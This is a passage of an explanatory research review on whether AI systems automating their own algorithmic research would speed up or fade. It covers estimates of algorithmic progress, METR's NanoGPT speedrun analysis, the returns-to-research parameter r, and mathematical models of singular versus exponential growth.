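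By this method, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The widely used figure of threefold progress a year comes from this estimate, which covers only *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

The fit can't easily separate the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger models, because both arrived together. It also assumes that every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that true growth could be as much as nine times slower as a result. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this criticism is potentially devastating. The estimated rate also compounds to a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain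 as large as 10,000-fold in their dataset.

### Why newer estimates are higher

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaced text prediction with a broader measure, a single scale for many AI tests that lets researchers compare models never evaluated on the same tests. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a study for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen capability levels, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them.

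| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 equation for text prediction | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, recalculated with newer data |
| 2025 combined scale, main model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 across model families |
| 2025 combined scale, simple regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| 2025 combined scale, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Catch-up lines, median | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 across capability levels |
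| Catch-up lines, weighted mean | 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 across capability levels |

Some of Scher's lines cover very short periods. The 30,000-fold figure comes from less than seven months of data and the twofold figure from five weeks. A reader objected that the results depended on two models known for wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher excluded them, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The two disagreed more about the method than about the likely outcome. The reader still expected roughly a 13-fold fall over the following year for one capability level. Scher expected 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

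Scher's figure differs from the older one partly because it measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. A developer catching up can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, which is called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Developers at the frontier can't do this because they have no stronger model to copy. The rate of progress at the frontier matters more for self-improvement, but measuring it directly would mean training models with old algorithms and modern amounts of compute.

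The newer estimates also include some of what developers do after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning training improved results on some science and mathematics tests by the same amount as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. But reasoning models use more compute per answer, and a measure based on training compute doesn't include it.

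Ho finds it plausible that better data accounts for most of the gain, and mentions that Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. A count of researchers' hours would miss such spending. He guesses that progress across all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range of two- to sixfold, taken from a 2024 study.

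Ho is uneasy about his own guess of tenfold progress a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' algorithms are not that different.

### Gains that grow with scale

One explanation is that a few changes became more valuable as training runs grew. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by retraining small models with modern components replaced by older ones. Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for changes they did not test still left the total below 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

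They then compared the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, with the transformer, which replaced it, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at an error level that small models can reach, and 29 times less at a lower error level. The advantage can grow like this if the new design's error falls faster as compute increases. Ignoring constant factors, suppose the old design's error falls as C^−a, where C is compute, and the new design's as C^−b. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs C^(b/a), so the advantage is C^(b/a − 1). If b is 10 per cent larger than a, every tenfold increase in compute raises the advantage by about 26 per cent, without any new discovery.

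Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain from the transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data, whose benefit also grows with scale, and 2.6-fold from everything else. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

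The measured rate of progress depends on the older algorithm used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but gains nothing after the initial doubling when compared with ordinary transformers.

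This evidence also relies on a long extrapolation, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much compute. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule still account for most of the gain if the gap between the exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller, but the trend might change at sizes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. They also left out post-training and ran no experiments on data. Ho points out that capabilities recently kept improving during a year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

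Still, if gains of this kind made up most of past progress, a forecaster cannot simply assume that algorithms will keep improving threefold or tenfold a year once AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. Those systems would need improvements that work without more compute, and by Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, such improvements contributed little between 2012 and 2023.

### Hours of work in the NanoGPT speedrun

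None of these estimates includes how much research produced the gains. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns include how much laboratories spend on each research input and how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside them. The best public substitute for this missing data is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up.

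In April, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3-fold and newly invented ones 1.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give roughly the total speed-up at that point. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with about a third of the later ones. That early invention was Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's numbers during training, which developers of much larger models have since adopted.

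In July METR (2026) estimated how many hours the records took. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8 per cent gain, or around 14 hours per 1 per cent. METR also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. Its estimates for those six records were too low, so METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58. After this adjustment, the rate since January 2025 was about 16 hours per 1 per cent gain, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. The total for all records was about 1,650 hours.

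A 1 per cent gain cost about the same when training took one and a half minutes as when it took three. This suggests that improvements did not get harder to find over that range, although METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider one. The contributors said they had better tools and intuitions but fewer ideas left to try, two changes that offset each other.

The 16 hours don't include about 500 further hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas, which is almost a third of METR's total for everybody. They also leave out the efforts of people who never set a record and the work behind borrowed ideas. Those ideas made early progress look very cheap, at about $200 per 1 per cent. The AI model estimated that an invented improvement took roughly eight times as much effort per 1 per cent as a borrowed one. Automated researchers who had used up the published ideas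 would need something closer to the higher amount of effort.

The speedrun also differs from work at a frontier laboratory. Its contributors needed little computing, and the two whom METR interviewed each used about $3,000 to $4,000 worth in total. They aimed to reduce training time, which can be done by getting more calculations per second out of the same chips, and the 700-fold improvement since 2019 in matching GPT-2 includes such gains. METR cites separate analyses by Whitfill and by Hans Gundlach, who used the speedrun in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Both estimate that the number of calculations fell only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold over seven years.

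AI agents have added a little. Four of the first 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person, and one of these systems, Station, found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. In a more controlled test, METR gave six AI models the code from record 78, a cluster of 32 chips and up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their code. GPT-5.5 achieved a gain of about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, as much as one or two human contributions. The competition's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but judged that changes worth 50 to 60 per cent of those gains were good enough to accept.

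METR summarises such results as an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same gain. The agent is better value only below that budget. Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300, but this depends heavily on the uncertain cost of human work. The horizon drops to $120 if people need only $1,000 for a 1 per cent gain, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5, or people and AI working together.

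### The paths nobody took

No speedrun record since January 2025 contributed more than 8 per cent, yet together they cut the training time by 57 per cent. If research effort and compute keep growing, it's reasonable to expect more small improvements like these over the next few years.

The forecast is weaker if compute stops growing. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which are hard to explore on the hardware of the day. Faster hardware would then lead to better algorithms by letting people test more of these ideas. If so, a steady yearly rate of algorithmic progress is partly due to hardware growth, and the two could slow down together.

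The record also contains only ideas that people tried and that worked, so it doesn't show how many ideas failed or include methods that nobody had a reason to try. It may also omit good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could perform worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large training runs. Researchers who screen ideas with small experiments would discard it, and so would automated researchers if they screened ideas the same way.

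Large jumps are especially hard to extrapolate because there have been so few. If breakthroughs as important as the transformer arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and one arrived in the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, then the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from one every two years to one every 400 years. This interval covers only how often such breakthroughs arrive, so it puts no limit on how large the next one could be.

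## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Each time AI systems improve their own algorithms, they can do more research on the same chips, but the next improvement is harder to find because they have already found the easiest ones. Progress speeds up if the extra research capacity outweighs the extra difficulty, and fades if it doesn't.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher that produces one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second,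 so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead requires only 50% more papers than the last (two, then three, then four and a half), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and in principle infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows if it takes more.

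### Deriving the threshold

Forecasters usually express this condition with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of a whole economy's technology. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research under way, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the speed by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work.

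The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If the team's size is constant, this rate stays the same every year when β is zero, but halves every time efficiency doubles when β is 1.

When β is above zero, human researchers can keep efficiency growing at a steady rate only if their numbers keep growing. The rise in L^λ must cancel the fall in A^(−β), so efficiency has to grow λ/β times as fast as research input. The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, *r*. If *r* is 2 and research input grows by 5 per cent a year, efficiency grows by about 10 per cent a year. Under steady growth, efficiency doubles *r* times whenever the total research done so far doubles.

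Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many researchers of the same quality. L is then proportional to A, so we can replace L^λ with A^λ, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, which is equivalent to *r* being above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows, but efficiency keeps rising.

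The letter *r* has another meaning in some of this literature. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A once AI supplies the labour, which is 1 + λ − β. Both the ratio and Ord's exponent have a threshold of 1, but they differ elsewhere. When λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues state their condition much as Ord does, using the total elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency.

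### Ten doublings at four values of r

If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to four cases in which the first doubling takes three months.

| *r* | Second doubling | First three doublings together | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.0 months | 12 months | 43 months | 160 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 9 months | 3 months | 30 months |
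| 1.2 | 2.7 months | 8 months | 1.1 months | 19 months |
| 2 | 2.1 months | 7 months | 4 days | 10 months |

Ten doublings make algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient. That takes more than 13 years if *r* is 0.7 and less than one year if *r* is 2.

The early doublings are much harder to tell apart. The second doubling takes only about six weeks longer at 0.7 than at 1.2, and published estimates of doubling times are far less precise than that. After the first year, an observer might still not be able to tell whether the process will fade or accelerate.

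Knowing *r* exactly would not be enough to predict the timetable, because *r* is the ratio of λ to β, and the timetable also depends on the difference between them. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, *r* is still 2, but ten doublings take about 17 months rather than 10. For a given *r*, heavy duplication of effort therefore makes both acceleration and fading more gradual.

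Self-improvement could be very fast in its first year even if it later fades. When AI systems take over research, the amount of research could jump within a short time, which would speed up progress whatever the value of *r*. Eth and Davidson roughly guess that efficiency, which they think now doubles about every six months, would then double every month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* is 0.7, efficiency still rises about 30-fold in ten months before the slowdown becomes obvious. They compare this increase with the current yearly growth in the capacity of the best AI systems, including growth from new hardware.

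### Estimating r from human research

Forecasters can estimate *r* before AI systems do all the research, because the equation relates research to results no matter who does the work. The quickest way is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found that this shortcut can be badly wrong. Its best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers log its playing strength and the number of tests they run on proposed changes. Between 2013 and 2024, the program's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of daily tests by 23 per cent, so the shortcut gives an *r* of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements of the program's progress, they got an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

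The shortcut fails because it assumes that research and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time. A team that never grows still makes improvements, but the shortcut would divide by its zero growth and make *r* infinite. The fuller estimate of *r* is below 1, whereas the shortcut's was above it, though the data do not rule out a value of 1. The fuller estimate also gives λ as 0.39 and β as 0.48. These values are so close that a program improving itself would slow down only gradually. If its first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about 40 months.

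For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average doubling time to measure progress. One number is not enough to solve an equation with several unknowns, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting range for *r* was very wide, with a 90 per cent chance that it lay between 0.03 and 37. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on each subject.

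| Field | Period | Median estimate of *r* | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a common kind of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but three of the ranges also include values below 1. Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and that estimate has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues started from the finding that solvers had gained as much from algorithms as from hardware, then assumed that the algorithms had improved at the traditional rate for computer chips, doubling every two years.

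Ho and Whitfill (Epoch AI, 2025) extended the work to language models. When they measured research input by the number of published papers, the median estimate of *r* was higher than for vision or reinforcement learning, and the whole 90 per cent range was above 1. They then tried a measure closer to what companies do, based on OpenAI's staff and compute spending between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold. Weighting compute at two thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, they found that total research input slightly more than tripled each year. The estimate they used for algorithmic efficiency had it tripling each year, so *r* is about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues similarly get a value of about 1 by assuming that efficiency and research input both triple each year.

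These figures near 1 look more precise than they are, because they assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. Using Ho's later guess of tenfold progress a year in the OpenAI calculation raises *r* to 2, and the ends of his 80 per cent interval give 0.6 and 3.4. Disagreement over how fast algorithms have improved therefore leads to disagreement over whether self-improvement would accelerate.

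Eth and Davidson give a higher estimate of *r*, roughly 1 to 4. They start from figures like those for computer vision, which measure how much less compute is needed for existing abilities. They then raise these figures to include new abilities and improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools. They think each of these two additions could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Counting both is reasonable, but the size of each adjustment is a judgement, and together they could raise an estimate of 0.5 to 2.

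### What the estimates leave out

Counting papers or authors in one field is a poor measure of the research behind its progress. The transformer uses residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network, and these owe much to work in computer vision that a count of language papers would miss. Similarly, counting OpenAI's staff leaves out the academics whose ideas the company uses. Ho and Whitfill think that including academia would probably raise *r*, because academic research has grown more slowly than the companies, so the same progress would correspond to less growth in input. But nobody knows how much computing academics used, and adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant work.

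The data may not even show that research input matters. Erdil and colleagues examined US economic data from 1948 to 2014 that other economists had used to argue that ideas are getting harder to find. They estimated *r* at about 0.25. However, the number of researchers and productivity had risen together so closely that the 67 years of data held only about as much information for telling λ and β apart as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers has no effect. Almost everyone rejects that possibility, but they do so because of general knowledge about research rather than these data.

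Research input may be both a cause and a result of fast progress, because companies hire researchers and buy chips when a field looks promising. Economists normally deal with this by finding something that changes the input and affects progress only through it. Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable for Stockfish.

A more serious problem for forecasts of self-improvement is that computing power also grew throughout the period, so the historical *r* reflects growth in both researchers and computers. With a fixed stock of chips, only the number of AI researchers would grow. Eth and Davidson reduce their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which the proportional contributions of labour and compute are fixed at one third and two thirds. Their estimates of *r* for vision, reinforcement learning and language models then fall by a factor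 of three, and all drop below 1.

That reduction may be too large. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If the compute needed for every useful experiment fell as fast as efficiency rose, the reduction would disappear. If useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest training runs, the reduction could be too small. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used company data to try to determine whether extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, but two versions of their model gave opposite results.

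Even a perfect estimate for human researchers might not apply to AI ones. Jones's equation describes economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, while automation could multiply it by thousands in a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. λ could also change. It would fall if thousands of copies of one model all produced the same ideas, and rise if they coordinated far better than people do.

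The derivation also treats progress as an increase in the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill object that people who worry about an intelligence explosion usually imagine AI systems becoming smarter, and that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would achieve little. Laboratories can use a gain in efficiency to train a better model instead of running more copies of the old one, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. If it is worth many, the effective *r* is higher than any of these estimates. Most of the estimates also measure training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers depends on how much compute each one needs to run. Training and running efficiency have probably improved at similar rates, but they may not continue to.

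*r* is unlikely to stay constant, because it has to reach zero when no better algorithm remains. Suppose it starts at 1.5 and falls in a straight line to zero. Progress accelerates until *r* drops below 1, a third of the way there, and then slows. Efficiency grows 100-fold before the slowdown begins if six orders of magnitude of improvement remain at the start, and more than 100,000-fold if sixteen remain.

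The evidence therefore suggests that self-improvement could either speed up or fade. Diminishing returns do not necessarily prevent acceleration, because several fields of software have shown returns that may be high enough for it. But the evidence does not support a confident prediction of acceleration, because the central estimates for AI fall below the threshold under one plausible treatment of compute.

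### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and from statistical analysis of messy historical data. They propose experiments, in which researchers can change one thing at a time.

One set of experiments would train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data to measure how much past progress came from better data. If data explains most of the gain, Ho and Whitfill would think a self-sustaining acceleration less likely. They acknowledge that this inference isn't certain, because AI systems might become good at producing and filtering data themselves.

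Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare the improvements they find. Random assignment would deal with the problem that successful teams attract more money. If teams with little compute did nearly as well as the others, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle to self-improvement. A further test would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If small runs reliably predicted the results of large ones, automated researchers could do most of their work with little compute.

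Tests at the largest scale need as much compute as a leading model, so only a few companies could run them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes. A laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour on a project instead of hiring and reassigning people. It could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both, which would be cheaper still. The answers would be opinions, but from people who regularly make decisions about staff and compute.

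A reader of Ho and Whitfill's proposal doubted that experiments like these would add much to existing machine-learning research, and suggested studying the tasks that AI systems would have to take over and what stops them, such as an inability to keep learning on the job. Such studies would help predict when automation arrives, but not whether progress accelerates afterwards, which depends on *r*.

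A short experiment with random budgets can show how much extra labour or compute speeds up research, which helps estimate λ, but the effect of β appears only as algorithms improve. Estimating β therefore requires a long record of the work behind each gain. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency should double the work needed for a further 1 per cent gain when *r* is at the threshold of 1, multiply it by 2.7 when *r* is 0.7, and raise it by 41 per cent when *r* is 2.

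The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest public example of such a record. Taken literally, its roughly constant cost per 1 per cent gain would put β near zero and make *r* enormous, but that pattern covers only one doubling on one small model. AI companies could keep similar records of their own research, over many doublings and at full scale. Eth and Davidson want them to measure their software progress continuously and disclose the results to trusted outsiders, so that people notice an acceleration early.

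## How the choice of growth equation changes the forecast

Jones's equation is convenient because changing a single number switches the forecast from fading progress to explosive growth. But the record of AI research gives no reason to prefer it over other equations that give almost the same results over a few years but very different long-run forecasts.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

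Toby Ord examines this choice in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He starts with the general power law

dA/dt = k × A^p

where A is the capability or efficiency of AI systems and k is a constant. When AI systems do all the research in Jones's equation, p is 1 + λ − β. If p is 0, A rises in a straight line, and if p is 1, it rises exponentially. If p is even slightly above 1, growth is singular.

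This jump from exponential to singular growth comes from the power law rather than from acceleration itself. Suppose instead that the pace of progress is some other function of capability, f(A). A small gain dA then takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times for every gain from the starting level A₀ upwards gives the time it takes to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral converges, meaning that the total time is finite even though the climb is infinite, growth is singular. If it diverges, A is finite at every date. (f(A) also has to stay above zero, or growth stops.)

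If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity in exactly one year. If f(A) = A log A, the time needed to reach a level A grows as log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no limit. A then grows doubly exponentially, which means that its logarithm grows exponentially. It eventually outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call a growth rate that rises without bound, as in the second case, a "Type I growth explosion" and infinite output in finite time, as in the first, a "Type II" one.

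Growth that never reaches infinity can still be very fast. If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, starting at 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously, it passes 10^80 in a little over five years.

The table compares three equations that start at the same level with that same growth rate. The rate stays constant in the first equation and rises in the other two, initially by the same amount.

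| Gain in efficiency | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A × (1 + 0.1 log A) | dA/dt = A^1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.3 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.9 years | 5.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 23 years | 12 years | 9 years |
| 100 orders of magnitude | 230 years | 32 years | 10 years |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 10 years |

The two accelerating curves reach a tenfold gain within six days of each other. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ severalfold, so data of this kind could not distinguish the curves, even though only one of them reaches infinity, in year ten. For a gain of ten orders of magnitude, near the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range for how much improvement remains possible, the choice between the two curves changes the date by three years, and the choice between accelerating and non-accelerating growth changes it by more than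 a decade.

Ord suggests one way that something like A log A could arise in practice. If A is the number of AI researchers and they share their findings, each one's productivity might rise with the logarithm of A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil argued similarly in 2003 that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size. But only a narrow range of equations lies between exponential and singular growth. Raising the logarithm in A log A to the power 1.01 is enough to make growth singular, and Ord concedes that ordinary diminishing returns could easily make it exponential or slower.

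### The equations people have tried

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) collects equations from economics, population studies and computer science. Growth is exponential when feedback is directly proportional to A, and somewhat stronger feedback usually produces a singularity. Sandberg therefore finds it unsurprising that so many models predict explosive growth. He thinks the harder question is whether such a model can also match reality closely.

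In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, larger populations have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its square and reaches infinity at a finite date. Rein Taagepera's earlier equations combined population and technology with limited natural resources. They also begin with growth towards infinity but switch to another kind of growth before reaching it.

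Two models of computing differ in a similar way. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as it long has. If the computers produce the knowledge, growth is singular. In Kurzweil's model, knowledge grows with both technology and computing resources, which gives doubly exponential growth. He assumed that computing resources grow at a steady rate regardless of knowledge. Sandberg points out that any feedback from knowledge to those resources would make this model singular too.

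Some modellers choose equations partly to avoid predicting infinite values. Kurzweil preferred the logarithmic form for that reason, and Sandberg describes economists who accepted a growth equation only if knowledge never becomes infinite and was not zero at any finite date in the past. Among power laws, only exponential growth meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. The standard theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take as marking where the theory stops applying. Similarly, a growth equation that fails as values approach infinity could still correctly predict a thousandfold gain before that.

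Historical data have not settled which growth equation fits even the world economy, where the record is much longer. Several researchers found that world population closely followed a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but it has departed from that curve since about 1970. The economist Robin Hanson found that a few periods of steady exponential growth fitted estimates of world output over two million years better than a hyperbola did. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first period, then every 909, then every 6.3. His pattern suggests another jump, to a growth rate perhaps 100 times higher, followed by steady growth rather than a rise to infinity. If two million years of rough data cannot rule out either pattern, a decade of data on algorithms is unlikely to identify the right curve.

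### Improvement in steps

In smooth equations, every gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord therefore models self-improvement as a series of steps, each of which adds f(A) to A.

If f(A) = A² again, with A starting at 1 and each trip lasting a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. A grows faster than exponentially but always stays finite. In the smooth version, A reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the stepped version has only reached 2.

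If the generation time is fixed, or has any minimum above zero, no function f can produce a singularity. Ord's theorem covers generation times that vary. Let T_n be the length of the nth trip round the loop and ΔA_n the improvement it brings. Growth is singular if and only if

- the sum of all the T_n is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

Both conditions are necessary for A to become infinite in finite time. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite. If the improvements have a finite sum, A can't rise above a fixed level, however quickly they arrive. The two conditions together are also sufficient, because infinitely many trips then finish within a finite period, and A passes every finite level before that period ends.

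Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, growth is not singular even if every trip multiplies A by 2^A. Shortening the nth trip to 1/n^1.01 years makes growth singular, even if that trip adds only 1/n to A. At the thousandth trip, the two times differ by 7 per cent.

The example of AI systems that double computer speed after two years, then one, then six months meets both conditions, because the steps add up to four years and the gains never shrink. It simplifies a model from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), which used smooth equations. In that model, money buys artificial computer scientists, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the total number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Solomonoff calculated that this total would reach infinity in 4.6 years if the first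 year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community, and in 21.5 years if the budget were a hundredth of that. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down and instead predicted hundredfold growth in about 11 years.

Now suppose that no step can take less than a month. The steps last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each one after that lasts a month. After four years, when speed would have become infinite without this floor, it is 64 times its starting level. From then on, it doubles every month, which is exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year. The floor removes the singularity but delays a thousandfold gain by only three and a half months and a millionfold gain by just over a year. A six-month floor delays the thousandfold gain by three years.

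Feedback loops in AI development have very different generation times. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and improving the software that gives a model its tools and instructions takes seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, so he regards growth that is faster than exponential but not singular as the default form of an explosion.

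He thinks a plausible course would start with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth would accelerate as AI shortened each round of improvement, settle into a much faster exponential once rounds could get no shorter, and level off as the possible improvements ran out. The argument that growth can't become infinite in finite time is strong, since it assumes only that each round takes some minimum time. The fast exponential is more speculative, because it requires every round to bring the same percentage gain. If improvements got harder to find soon after automation, that phase could be short or never happen.

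Standard growth equations omit several features, including a minimum generation time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds researchers' ability to divide up work and recombine the results. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing to knowledge. If the ability to divide and recombine work improves slowly, a rapidly growing artificial workforce could speed up research much less than its size suggests.

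### A threshold with a delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, keeps a smooth equation but adds a delay. Capability, x, is the logarithm of how much cheaper it has become to do a fixed set of research tasks equally well. In simplified notation, its growth is

dx/dt = b × f(x) × e^Φ

Here b is the baseline pace of research, f(x) falls as improvements get harder to find, and Φ is the boost from AI. The boost depends on how capable AI systems were a time τ earlier, because an improvement has to go through testing, training and deployment before it helps anyone do research.

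Three quantities determine whether a small gain grows or dies away. The *recursive gain*, a, is how strongly extra capability could raise later research productivity. Only a fraction of that, χ, survives the development process. *Frontier hardness*, σ, is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. Burtsev combines them into a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

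R = χa / σ

If a small improvement makes later research 3 per cent more productive, after losses, and makes the next improvements 2 per cent harder to find, R is 3/2, or 1.5. The effect grows with each cycle when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1.

This threshold is closely related to the one in Jones's equation. If x is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, with no delay and constant coefficients, then the surviving gain is λ and the hardness is β, so R equals λ/β, the returns to software research. Burtsev also notes that the threshold resembles the condition Cunningham and colleagues derived. The difference is that R describes only the current situation, so it can rise above 1 for a while and then fall back, and a value above 1 does not imply a singularity.

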